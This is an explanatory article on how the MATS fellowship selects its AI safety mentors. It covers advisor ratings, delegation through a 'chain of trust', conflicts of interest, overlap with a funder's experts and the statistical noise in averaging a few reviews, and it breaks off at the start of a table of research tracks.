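# How MATS selects its mentors: advisor ratings and a portfolio of research agendas

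## What MATS is and why it has to choose among mentors

MATS is a fellowship for people starting out in AI safety, which is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Each fellow works full time for ten to twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor, a more experienced researcher in the field. Most fellows work in Berkeley, California, and a smaller group works in London. The name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Ryan Kidd co-directed the programme from 2022 and became its chief executive in 2026.

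For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, and covers housing, food and travel. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, and MATS reports accepting about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts. The programme has grown from five participants in its pilot to places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. MATS added its first autumn cohort in 2026, which brought it to three cohorts a year, and by August 2026 it reported having supported over 630 researchers.

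### What a mentor decides

A mentor meets fellows (MATS called them "scholars" until 2025) for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between. MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda, meaning a connected programme of research with an explanation of how it would reduce risks from AI. Every project falls within the mentor's agenda, but mentors vary in how much they dictate. In a Summer 2026 stream on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors set the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. In a more theoretical stream, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, mentor and fellows were to discuss the mentor's current work and settle on a topic by the second week.

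The choice of mentors therefore affects the field's direction more than the choice of any one fellow. When MATS turns down a fellow, someone else takes the place and probably works on much the same thing, whereas turning down a mentor removes an agenda from that cohort unless another mentor shares it. In Winter 2024-25, mentors picked their own fellows, and the median fellow's mentor had three. Mentors also affect fellows' careers after the programme. Kidd said on Jacob Haimes's podcast, *Into AI Safety*, that many alumni have done well partly because they leave with references from top researchers, who are often the people others in the field consult about strategy.

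MATS is also large relative to the field it trains researchers for. Around the time of its Winter 2023-24 cohort, it compared its roughly 60 fellows with about 500 technical AI safety researchers worldwide. It acknowledged that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the field's make-up.

Fellows have some independence. Kidd wrote in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), a reply to critics of fast growth, that MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer" on their mentors' views, and that several had switched mentors when their interests diverged. But fellows can only switch to mentors MATS has already accepted.

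MATS sorts its mentors into tracks, which are broad categories of research. For Winter 2024-25 it had five:

- Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that loomed large in earlier cohorts, tries to break the network down into parts whose workings a person can follow.
- Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do and what it tends to do, including whether it has dangerous capabilities.
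- Oversight and control covers two related problems. Work on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks where people struggle to check the answers. Work on control starts from the possibility that a system is acting against its users, and looks for safeguards that would hold anyway.
- Governance and strategy is research on the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI.
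- Agency, in MATS's usage, means modelling ideal agents, how they interact, and how some can be aligned with others. In practice the track takes in cooperative AI, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is), value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and shard theory, which pictures an agent's values as many separate pieces that different situations call up.

MATS admits that these categories are coarse, and they have since changed. The 2026 application rounds had seven tracks, including one called Empirical, which presumably covers most of the interpretability, evaluations and control work. This change makes it hard to compare cohorts by track over several years.

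MATS calls the spread of mentors and fellows across research agendas in one cohort its portfolio. It borrows the word from investment and similarly reasons that what a mentor adds depends on who else is already in. A sixth interpretability mentor may add less to the cohort than the only applicant working on a neglected question, even if the interpretability mentor is the better researcher.

### From personal acquaintance to an advisory board

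Kidd was one of the five people in the pilot, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored. He took charge of choosing mentors for the next programme, in summer 2022. He told Haimes that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him, or who were spending time at the same Berkeley offices as he was. In a comment on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd put the acceptance rate for mentors at 100% that summer and 27% for Winter 2026. Kidd found the summer 2022 mentors himself, so most of the selection happened before anyone applied and isn't reflected in the 100%.

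That cohort had about 30 participants, and MATS then got funding for 60. Kidd said his method later struck him as "very arbitrary" for something that could affect the future of the field. A memo against "mass movement building" in AI safety was circulating at the time, and he took two arguments from it. The first was that an influx of weak researchers would dilute a young field. Kidd disputes this, arguing in his 2025 post that funders and training programmes can keep their standards high however many people turn up. He accepted the second, which was about founder effects. In a small field, the research directions that early programmes emphasise can have a lasting influence, since the first people trained go on to hire and teach the next.

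All this is Kidd's recollection some years later, and his 2023 reply to the critics does not discuss founder effects. It deals with the shortage of jobs for alumni, the risk of training people who go on to make AI more capable, and deference to mentors. By early 2024, though, the worry about steering the field had certainly become part of how MATS picked mentors. For Winter 2023-24 its executives read the expressions of interest themselves and weighed six considerations:

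- how much the agenda would reduce catastrophic risk at the margin
- what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda
- whether the work had "exploration value", for instance as the possible start of a new paradigm
- how much experience the person had in research and mentoring
- what the person would do with the time otherwise
- how supporting the person would shape ideas and talent in the wider field

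So MATS was already asking outside experts for their views, but informally, and its own executives did the weighing.

Interpretability featured in 52% of the resulting cohort's final presentations, and mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. MATS then announced that it would set up an advisory board of senior figures in AI safety to inform the choice of mentors, both to improve its decisions and to make it accountable to more people. At the same time, it announced that it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight and control, and take on more governance mentors. This timing matters in judging who is responsible for the later portfolio, because MATS staff had decided which way it should move before the board rated any applicants.

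### More applicants than places

For Winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor. The application form asked how many fellows each expected to take on average, and their answers added up to about 223. MATS planned for 80 fellows, a little over a third of that total and too few to give each applicant even one.

One reader, commenting on MATS's own account of these numbers, called the 87 applications "wild", having assumed that senior researchers didn't have time to supervise anyone. Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Mentorship can be the bottleneck despite so many applications if the programme runs out of places before it runs out of willing mentors. This seems to be what happened, since Kidd told Haimes that MATS turns away at least a hundred applicants who clear its bar for excellence.

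MATS had 115 mentor applicants for Summer 2025 and, according to Kidd, 275 for Summer 2026, which roughly fits the 2.2-fold yearly growth he reported in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, and the research talent MATS deployed only 1.25-fold. Kidd said that MATS had to reject about 80% of the 275. That would leave about 55, well short of the 100 mentors in MATS's description of the Summer 2026 cohort. Perhaps the 100 includes every co-mentor in a shared stream, while the 55 counts only applications.

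### Three aims and a chain of trust

*MATS mentor selection*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains MATS's procedure. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, was the primary author, and Kidd scoped, managed and edited the project. Kidd had built the first version of the selection process, and Filan took it over and ran it for about a year and a half. Filan's author page dates the post to 10 January 2025, four days after the Winter 2024-25 cohort began, so the post describes choices MATS had already made. Filan and Kidd expected to use almost the same process for Summer 2025.

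MATS gave three aims. It wanted to base its decisions on expert opinion about the quality of research directions. It wanted those opinions to come from a range of perspectives within the field, covering governance, security and other approaches as well as alignment. It also wanted to consider how good the applicants were at mentoring, using its own records and whatever the experts knew. The first aim is about research directions, but the experts rate people, each applying with a background and some proposed projects. A high rating might reflect a promising agenda, a strong researcher or a good supervisor, and it's impossible to tell which from the number alone.

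To meet the aims MATS delegates, in what Filan and Kidd call a "chain of trust". It has four links:

1. MATS staff choose the advisors, outside experts from across the field (12 of them for Winter 2024-25).
2. The advisors choose the mentors, in the sense that they rate the applicants and staff work mainly from the ratings.
3. The mentors choose the fellows.
4. The fellows often choose their specific projects.

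MATS delegates because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, and a judgement about agent foundations, for example, is better left to someone who works on it. MATS still keeps some input and oversight at every stage. Kidd explained the approach to Haimes as using the wisdom of crowds. He had wanted a crowd that had thought about the question for a very long time, something like the top forecasters of AI safety. The advisors might be poor at picking fellows, so the mentors make that choice. MATS described the process publicly partly because it hoped that funders and collaborators would trust it, even though MATS would not disclose what a given advisor had written about a given applicant.

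Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS's biggest problem is roughly that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, which makes the programme much harder to steer. Delegation only partly solves this. Staff no longer need to judge every agenda, but they still need to know whose judgement to rely on, and a mistake there affects the mentors, fellows and projects.

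Such a mistake would also be hard to detect from results. Kidd told Haimes that MATS has studied for years where its alumni work, what organisations they start and who takes up their research, but that he still finds it hard to tell what would have happened without the programme. To count a job as a success, MATS also has to judge which organisations do valuable work, and it consults the same advisors, among others, about that. If the advisors share a blind spot, it will affect both the selection of mentors and part of the evidence about whether the selection worked.

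The way MATS matches fellows with mentors has changed since Filan and Kidd described it. For Winter 2024-25, people applied to particular mentors and answered questions specific to each, some of them quite hard, and each application was assessed separately. In the 2026 round for Winter 2027, everyone first submitted a general application, and MATS evaluated applicants centrally before any mentor saw their files. Applicants to the Empirical track took one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, and those who passed ranked the streams they wanted to join. Mentors then reviewed and ranked the people who had applied to their streams, and a matching process used both sets of rankings to decide offers.

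Mentors still have a large say, but only over applicants who pass MATS's screening. MATS also tested some applicants centrally in earlier years, but for programming ability. Research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, is closer to what MATS left mentors to judge under the chain of trust. According to MATS, the team that runs the current screening is also responsible for selecting the mentors.

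## Choosing the advisors and deciding what to disclose about them

MATS staff have the most direct control over the first link in the chain of trust, the choice of advisors. For Winter 2024-25, they listed about 100 candidates, cut the list to about 30 and invited everyone who remained. Twelve were available. MATS wanted people with experience in AI existential safety, the part of the field concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The 12 came from safety nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmaking organisations and the safety teams of companies that build the largest models.

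Most advisors selected more than one field, so the counts overlap:

| Field | Advisors (of 12) | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 6 | |
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 concept-based, 5 mechanistic |
| Alignment evaluations and demonstrations | 5 | 3 of them also on dangerous capabilities |
| Governance, national security and information security | 5 | 4 governance and policy, 4 national security, 3 information security |
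| Scalable oversight | 3 | |
| Cooperative AI, agent foundations and value alignment | 3 | 2 cooperative AI, 2 value alignment, 1 agent foundations |

The main counts add up to 28, so the average advisor appears in more than two rows, and some of the six advisors in the control row may mainly work on something else. Only one advisor worked on agent foundations. Advisors mostly rated applicants in areas they knew, but every application except one had at least three reviewers, so at least two of an agent foundations applicant's reviewers would normally have come from other fields.

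A panel like this can end up biased toward people who have time to serve on it. With a median of four reviews for each of 87 applications, an advisor had roughly 30 to read. Those who agree may well be people who already work with MATS and care how it turns out, while a government official or a theorist with no ties to Berkeley has less reason to accept. Refusals also affect small fields the most. If half of the dozen control researchers on a short list are busy, the panel still gets six, but a field with two names on the list can easily end up with none.

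It is hard to say whether this happened, because MATS published the fields of the 12 advisors who served but not of the 30 it invited. Filan and Kidd suspected their sample of advisors had "potential lingering biases", and they gave this as one reason for accepting some applicants with middling ratings.

The panel has since grown. MATS added at least five advisors for Summer 2025, and Kidd told Haimes that 30 advisors reviewed the 275 applications for Summer 2026. A panel of 30 depends less on who is free in a given month. But applications grew faster than the panel, rising from about seven per advisor to about nine. Kidd did not break down the 30 advisors by field.

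Kidd also said that, before the ratings, MATS asked its advisors which researchers it should work with, then approached those researchers and others. It later asked the advisors what they thought of the resulting applications. The advisors therefore affect who applies as well as who gets in. A researcher none of them knows can still apply, but without the invitation and perhaps without anyone on the panel who can vouch for the work.

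### Whether to name the advisors

At first MATS published its advisors' fields but not their names. When Austin Chen asked in the comments on the post whether the list was public, Kidd said it wasn't (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong). MATS expected advisors to rate more honestly if they didn't have to fear public pressure or backlash, as in anonymous peer review. Chen accepted this and thanked MATS for writing about the process at all.

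Another commenter found the published figures close to useless, because knowing that an advisor had worked at a large AI company or was interested in control revealed very little about the advisor's judgement, especially without individual profiles. The commenter argued that if MATS wanted people to trust its criteria, it should be more specific or, better, name the advisors so that people could hold someone accountable.

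Kidd replied that MATS had promised not to reveal advisors' identities without their consent, and that forcing disclosure might defeat the purpose of anonymous review. He wrote that the integrity of the process, as at most academic journals, depends on the editors, here the MATS team and its primary funders. He conceded that a list of names without ratings might satisfy the public and still protect the reviewers, and said MATS would explore this with its advisors.

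Oliver Habryka, answering Kidd, called disclosure a messy trade-off, but said the aggregate figures did not give him enough evidence to audit a chain of trust independently. He suggested letting advisors opt in to being named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a MATS donor, does something similar with its grant recommenders, and Habryka thought having some names helped even though only a minority had gone public. He also objected to the comparison with journals. He wrote that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and that anonymous review is a recent invention without a great track record. For much longer, he said, editors had made the decisions with help from named referees.

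Habryka offered no evidence in the thread about the track record, and MATS's process is a mixture of the two models. Its staff know who gave each rating and can discount a reviewer they distrust, much as an old-fashioned editor could. Only applicants and the public lack this information. Kidd's argument from candour supports hiding who said what much better than it supports hiding who sat on the panel. An advisor who gives a famous researcher a 4 has reason to want that rating kept private, but publishing the advisor's name alone doesn't reveal it.

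The protection is weaker in small fields. If a rejected applicant works on agent foundations and the panel has one known specialist in it, the applicant can probably guess who wrote one of the reviews. This may be a reason for some advisors to stay unnamed, especially if advisors stick closely to their own areas.

MATS later did roughly what Habryka had proposed, naming ten of the 12 advisors in a comment: Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey, Adam Gleave, Lawrence Chan, Alex Lawsen, Lewis Hammond and Michael Aird. The other two had asked not to be named. All ten advised again for Summer 2025, and MATS named five additions: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas.

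An outsider who knows the advisors' names can look up where they work, read their publications and form a view of their judgement, which was impossible with only the counts by field. The outsider can also see whether the advisors stood to gain from the selection. But the names don't show who rated whom, how generous each advisor was, which conflicts of interest they declared or when staff overruled them. Someone who suspects that advisors favour their own style of research can find out what that style is, but can't test whether the advisors' ratings followed it.

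### Advisors who were also mentors

For each applicant, the rating form asked advisors whether they had a conflict of interest, and MATS says it took the answers into account when it looked at average ratings. It also ignored any rating that advisors gave themselves. That rule implies that some advisors also applied to mentor, and at least five of the ten named advisors are among the 34 people MATS listed as mentors for the same cohort. Perez and Shlegeris were in the oversight and control track, Nanda and Sharkey in interpretability, and Hobbhahn in evaluations. The true number could be higher because two advisors are unnamed and the list seems incomplete. It has 34 names, but the post counts 38 mentors even with co-mentors counted as one.

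There are decent reasons to use mentors as advisors. They know what supervising a fellow involves, and the field is too small to have a second set of senior researchers with no stake in the outcome. But discarding self-ratings removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. Places for fellows were scarce, so an advisor who wanted some of them was also rating competitors. A typical application got four reviews, so a single rating could count for about a quarter of the average.

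Colleagues are a bigger complication. According to the same list, 12 of the 29 other mentors shared an employer with one of the five. Perez was one of seven mentors from Anthropic, Nanda one of six from Google DeepMind, and Shlegeris one of two from Redwood Research. Sharkey and Hobbhahn both worked at Apollo Research. None of this shows that anyone rated a colleague, or did so unfairly. Two people at Google DeepMind may barely know each other, and these organisations employ many of the field's experienced researchers, so any good selection would probably include several of them. But how colleagues were treated could affect a large part of the cohort, and Filan and Kidd did not define what counted as a conflict.

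Kidd gave a fuller account in November 2025, writing that MATS requires people to declare and mitigate conflicts of interest along reporting chains, within the same organisation, with romantic or sexual partners and with frequent research collaborators. If these rules already applied in Winter 2024-25, they would have covered the 12 colleagues. He did not specify what mitigation involves, which could range from adding a note beside the rating to discarding it. The documents on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page also include a conflict-of-interest policy, but it is for the organisation as a whole, and charities mostly write such policies for their directors and staff.

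Conflict-of-interest rules like these don't cover intellectual sympathy. Two interpretability researchers at different companies who have never written a paper together have no conflict to declare, yet both benefit if interpretability stays well regarded. Excluding them would be a mistake, because they are the people best able to judge interpretability work. The practical remedy is to choose advisors who disagree with one another, and Kidd wrote in the same comment that MATS deliberately puts divergent thinkers on the committee.

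### Experts shared with the funder

When Kidd named MATS's primary funders as editors of the process alongside its staff, he presumably meant mainly Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. MATS had other donors in 2024, including the Foresight Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, but Kidd focused on Open Philanthropy when he told Haimes how MATS had survived while many projects from 2022 had not. He said that from the beginning he tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions, so that MATS could replicate the method and improve on it. This led to the mentor selection committee. Kidd said it comprised the top experts that the funder "did and would consult", and that MATS explicitly based its mentor portfolio on them. The funder liked the system and gave more money over time.

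Haimes called this a red flag, or maybe an orange one, because it sounded to him as if MATS chose its mentors entirely according to how it got its funding. "Not at all", Kidd answered. He conceded that in the early days MATS had discussed more with the funder's grant managers which kinds of research they wanted to support. But for at least the past two and a half years, he said, MATS had acted almost as a regranter, an organisation that receives money and decides for itself who gets it. He said Coefficient Giving trusted the process, and MATS did not consult it on the choices. Other funders, including Longview Philanthropy and perhaps the Navigation Fund, had been more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support, according to Kidd.

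Kidd was speaking in early 2026, so the two and a half years he mentioned began around the middle of 2023, before the advisory board existed. If he is right, nobody at Coefficient Giving told the board which mentors to pick. That answers the accusation that the funder gives orders, but Haimes's worry doesn't depend on orders. A funder that never comments on applicants can still get much the same mentors it would have chosen if the people choosing are the ones it already listens to. A researcher whose agenda these experts think is hopeless may fail to get a grant and then fail to become a mentor. The second rejection will look like independent confirmation of the first, even though both partly reflect the same opinion. The funder's trust in MATS is open to a similar doubt, since it would be approving a portfolio that its own experts had helped to pick.

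How much this matters depends on how far the two groups of experts overlap, and Kidd's phrase "would consult" could cover almost any respected researcher. The field is small enough that two organisations looking for its most senior researchers would independently arrive at many of the same names. Experts who advise the same funder may also disagree with each other. Checking the overlap properly would require both Coefficient Giving's list of experts and MATS's.

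At least three of the mentors MATS listed for autumn 2026 work at the funder, Coefficient Giving, and one had recently moved into grantmaking. All three have backgrounds in biosecurity, so this is weak evidence about the choice of AI research agendas, but Kidd's rule about conflicts within an organisation would apply if any of the advisors work there too.

Kidd also made what he called a strong claim, that it is very hard to find things worth funding that Coefficient Giving hasn't already funded. This may be because the funder is thorough, but he would also get that impression if he had set out to reproduce the funder's judgement and succeeded. Later in the same conversation he said that a lot of work that should get funding does not, and that part of the difficulty is working out how to get into the "advisor network". He thought researchers could get in fairly easily by publishing an excellent,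 well-cited paper and getting a great reference from a top researcher. MATS fellows can get that reference from their mentors, whom the advisors helped to choose.

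## Rating the applicants and filling the portfolio

People who wanted to mentor in Winter 2024-25 began by filling in an application. MATS asked for their field, their experience in research and mentoring, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they might take. Staff passed the applications to the 12 advisors. For each applicant, an advisor could enter:

- an overall rating from 1 to 10
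- the minimum number of fellows the applicant should have
- the ideal number of fellows
- how confident the advisor was in the rating
- whether the advisor had a conflict of interest
- notes in free text

Some advisors left fields blank. Filan and Kidd didn't explain what a 5 or a 7 stood for, so one advisor's 7 may have meant something different from another's. Fifteen applicants got five reviews, one more than the median, and one late applicant got a single review.

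### Cut-offs and diversity picks

Staff worked mainly from each applicant's average rating and the recommended numbers of fellows, but also considered the advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average of 7 or above. From those between 5 and 7, it chose some "diversity picks", whose work would make the cohort's research more diverse. In close cases, staff also read the advisors' notes.

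MATS chose cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to get highly rated mentors and partly to end up with about 80 fellows. With money for 120 fellows, it might have set the upper cut-off at 6.5, which would have automatically admitted some applicants who instead needed a staff decision. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that the advisors thought an agenda was bad.

For certain neglected research areas, staff paid special attention to the ratings from advisors who specialised in them. This makes sense, because a governance expert's rating of agent foundations work is probably a poor guide to its quality. But the panel had so few specialists in agent foundations and cooperative AI that in those areas the extra weight went to one or two people.

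### Dividing up the fellows

Staff also used the advisors' ratings to help decide how many fellows each accepted mentor got, along with the number the advisors recommended. For returning mentors, they added ratings from former fellows and from MATS's research managers, who support fellows and mentors during the programme. Staff had no such record of supervision for new mentors, so they relied on the application and what the advisors knew.

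Applicants asked for about 2.6 fellows each on average, and accepted mentors ended up with about two. Fifteen mentors had exactly two in the provisional allocation. More mentors had three to five than in Summer 2024.

Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. Staff offered the spare places to other mentors based on their average ratings, how many fellows the advisors had recommended for them and what the mentors themselves wanted. They also added mentors from a waiting list, considering their ratings and whether they would make the research more diverse. The cohort still had 77 fellows, three short of the target, even though the mentors who applied had asked for 223. Filan and Kidd said only that they had been less successful than they hoped at adding mentors and fellows. People on a waiting list may have made other plans by the time an offer comes, and a mentor who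 joins late has less time to find suitable fellows.

MATS also openly made an exception for one applicant who expressed interest after staff expected to have settled the numbers, because that person was very prominent in AI existential safety. This may be the late applicant with one review. The exception is easy to defend, since the advisors would probably have rated such a person highly, and one mentor out of about 38 hardly changes the cohort. Still, an unknown researcher who missed the deadline would presumably have had to wait for the next round.

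### What an average hides

The following ratings are invented, but they show how the rule of thumb works with four reviews each.

| Invented applicant | Ratings | Average | Under the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 7.5 | Accepted |
| B | 10, 9, 4, 3 | 6.5 | Staff decide |
| C | 6, 6, 7, 6 | 6.25 | Staff decide |
| D | 10, 3, 3, 3 | 4.75 | Rejected |

B and C have nearly the same average rating, but the advisors disagree much more about B. Everyone thinks C is fairly good, while two advisors think B is among the best applicants they have seen and two think B shouldn't be in the programme. Whether to take B depends on which advisors are right, and MATS can't tell that from the average.

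B's result is also fragile, because adjustments to the ratings matter most for applicants who divide the advisors. If the advisor who gave the 3 has a conflict of interest and staff discard that rating, B's average rises to 7.7 and B gets in automatically. If staff instead count specialists' ratings double, B's weighted average is 7.5 if the specialists gave the 10 and the 9, but 5.5 if they gave the 4 and the 3. C stays between 6.1 and 6.4 whichever two ratings staff double. MATS didn't publish a formula for confidence, conflicts or specialism, and may not have had one.

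D is a harder case because one advisor gave it the highest possible rating, yet it falls below the range from which staff choose diversity picks. For an ordinary project, leaving it out is probably right, since three out of four experts think it's weak. But Kidd told Haimes that MATS may want something like 20 different "moonshot bets", and most experts will often expect a long shot to fail. To find long shots, a programme might do better to ask whether any well-informed advisor is very excited. The danger is that almost any agenda has one enthusiast somewhere, and a panel of 12 or 30 people will include a few who are easily excited.

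### How much luck there is at the cut-off

An average of four ratings is imprecise even when advisors don't disagree sharply. An applicant's true score here means the average that a very large number of suitable advisors would give. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around that score, about two-thirds of them fall within 1.5 points of it, and the average of four independent ratings has a standard error of 1.5/√4, or 0.75 points.

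An applicant with a true score of 6.5 reaches 7 only if their average rating is at least half a point too high. That is two-thirds of a standard error, so on a normal curve it happens about 25% of the time. An applicant with a true score of 7.5 is equally likely to fall below 7. More reviews reduce the 6.5 applicant's chance of reaching 7 slowly, from about 37% with one review to 28% with three and 9% with 16. So if staff rely on one specialist's rating in a neglected area, they get a better-informed judgement but lose the benefit of averaging.

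Unlucky ratings near 7 do less harm to an applicant in a neglected area. Someone who deserves a 7.5 but averages 6.8 goes into the group from which staff choose diversity picks, where an unusual agenda has an advantage over a fifth proposal on a popular topic. For unusual agendas, the cut-off at 5 matters more than the one at 7, because the rule of thumb excludes everyone below 5.

### Evidence from grant review

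The 1.5 is an assumption, and MATS did not publish how closely its advisors agreed. The closest evidence comes from studies of research grants, where several experts also score the same application.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the US National Institutes of Health's review process. They had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

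That result is probably too pessimistic a guide to MATS, whose advisors saw everyone who applied. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, cautioned against taking such a result at face value and noted that the mock review had used only top-quality proposals. If all the applications are good, reviewers have little real difference to agree on.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger and more ordinary sample of 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Depending on the funder, reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. There were about 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, close to MATS's median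 of four. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, would take between 8 and 14 reviewers.

These data also suggest that 1.5 is a reasonable guess. At the Research Council of Norway, which supplied most of the reviews, scores on a scale from 1 to 7 had a standard deviation of 1.08, and single reviews had a reliability of about 0.23. Without the real differences between applications, the standard deviation would be about 0.95 points, equivalent to about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

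Correcting for harsh and generous advisors may do little to make ratings more consistent. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement in the Norwegian reviews by roughly 1.5%, because most of the disagreement was about particular applications. Hand-picked subject experts also disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. The experts may have noticed real problems that others missed, or they may have received the harder applications. Matching advisors to their own fields, as MATS does, may make ratings better informed without making them more consistent.

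Discussion among advisors might not help much either. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported results from a related study that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another without getting closer to what another panel would decide. Filan and Kidd described no meeting of advisors to discuss scores, and this evidence suggests MATS loses little without one.

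AI safety is a small field, so a MATS advisor, unlike a typical grant reviewer, may have known an applicant's work for years before seeing the form. This could make MATS's ratings more consistent than Norwegian grant scores, but several advisors could also agree for the wrong reason, because they are relying on the same reputation.

### The bands of Summer 2026

For Summer 2026, Kidd described to Haimes a procedure with percentages in place of fixed scores. MATS accepted the top 10% unconditionally and rejected the bottom 40%, "give or take". It then settled the middle in three ways:

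- Returning mentors were in or out according to the ratings they had received from their fellows and from MATS staff.
- Among new mentors, MATS looked for agendas on a list it had written of those that seemed topical, interesting and deserving of a boost.
- It made the remaining picks on merit.

Of the 275 applicants, the top 10% is about 27 people and the bottom 40% is 110, which leaves about 137 in the middle. If MATS accepted about 55 applicants, about 28 came from the middle, which fits Kidd's remark that the middle supplied about half of the accepted mentors. An applicant in the middle had about a one in five chance of being accepted.

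If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.50, as at the less reliable Norwegian funders, and scores followed a normal curve, a different set of equally good advisors would put many applicants in different bands. If this second panel rated the same 275 people, it would automatically accept only about nine of the 27 the first panel accepted automatically. About 16 of the others would land in the middle band and two or three in the bottom 40%. Of the 110 people the first panel rejected outright, the second would reject about 60% and put about three in its top 10%.

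So complete reversals would be rare, but many applicants would move into or out of the middle. This is a decent argument for a wide middle band, because small differences in the ratings there mean little and staff may as well use other information. It also makes "unconditionally" sound too strong for the top 10%.

Grant reviewers seem to agree more easily on weak applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since the fundable scores covered a much narrower range than the unfundable ones. Reviewers' scores differed by more points on the poor applications. For a yes or no decision, though, MATS can probably trust its bottom band more than its top one,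 provided the 40% line is well below the standard for acceptance.

### Fewer places per applicant

The share of applicants whom MATS accepts as mentors has fallen a long way since 2022, though not steadily.

| Cohort | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | | | 100% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 87 | About 38, counting co-mentors as one | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 50% |
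| Winter 2026 | | | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | About 55, from Kidd's 80% rejection rate | About 20% |

The Summer 2025 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025* page. A LessWrong commenter had earlier counted 55 mentors on MATS's website, which gives an acceptance rate of 47%. The rate was higher that summer than the previous winter, even though there were more applicants, partly because MATS had 98 fellows to place and assigned fewer to each mentor, about 1.7 on average. MATS can therefore accept more mentors without more funding, as long as each is willing to take fewer fellows.

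A lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that the standard has risen, since the extra applicants could be weaker. Kidd evidently thinks many are strong, since he told Haimes that for two or three years he has been giving other programmes the details of excellent applicants who didn't get into MATS. If his estimate of 100 to 150 such people refers to one round, it roughly matches the number MATS rejected from the middle band in Summer 2026.

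Shared streams are still the most likely explanation for the difference between the last row of the table and the 100 mentors that MATS announced for Summer 2026. That summer had a "megastream", a group of mentors to whom fellows submitted one joint application. In its opening session, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. If these mentors had also applied to MATS jointly, 55 successful applications could easily cover 100 people. The number of fellows fits this too. The 120 fellows average 2.2 per successful application, which is close to the two per mentor in Winter 2024-25, when MATS counted co-mentors as one. They average only 1.2 per mentor if divided among 100 mentors.

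But MATS described the joint application only from the fellows' side, so this is a guess. If 100 of the 275 applicants got in individually, the acceptance rate was 36%, and more than 70 of those accepted came from the middle band. We can't tell from the published figures whether they did.

### What staff now decide

According to Kidd's numbers, advisors' ratings alone decided about half of the acceptances and half of the rejections in Summer 2026. MATS didn't publish how many of the 38 mentors in Winter 2024-25 had averaged 7 or above, so it's impossible to tell whether staff had more discretion in Summer 2026 than in that earlier cohort.

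Staff weren't entirely free in choosing the other half either. A returning mentor's record includes ratings from fellows, who have no obvious reason to care about the balance of the portfolio. If "merit" mostly meant the advisors' ratings, staff were following the panel there too. Their own views on research mattered most in the list of agendas to boost, but Kidd didn't say how many mentors got in because of that list.

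Kidd said that Juan Gil, MATS's new programme lead, would take over mentor selection from Filan. The menu on MATS's *Jake Mendel* page, a mentor profile, invites applications to mentor in Winter and Summer 2027 together. If one review covers both cohorts, an unlucky set of ratings could keep an applicant out for longer than before, but staff would also have two cohorts in which to place an agenda they wanted.

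Some of this discretion would be hard to give to the advisors under the current arrangement. On the Winter 2024-25 form, advisors said how good an applicant was and how many fellows the person should have. The form had no question about whether MATS already had enough people working on the same problem, though advisors could use the notes to comment on the cohort as a whole. Most advisors had also rated only some of the applicants, so the staff were the ones who could see the whole list.

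## Does the selection narrow the field?

For Winter 2024-25, MATS published counts of applicants, mentors and fellows in each of its five tracks. The applicant counts add up to 86, one fewer than the 87 who applied.

| Track | Applicants | Mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
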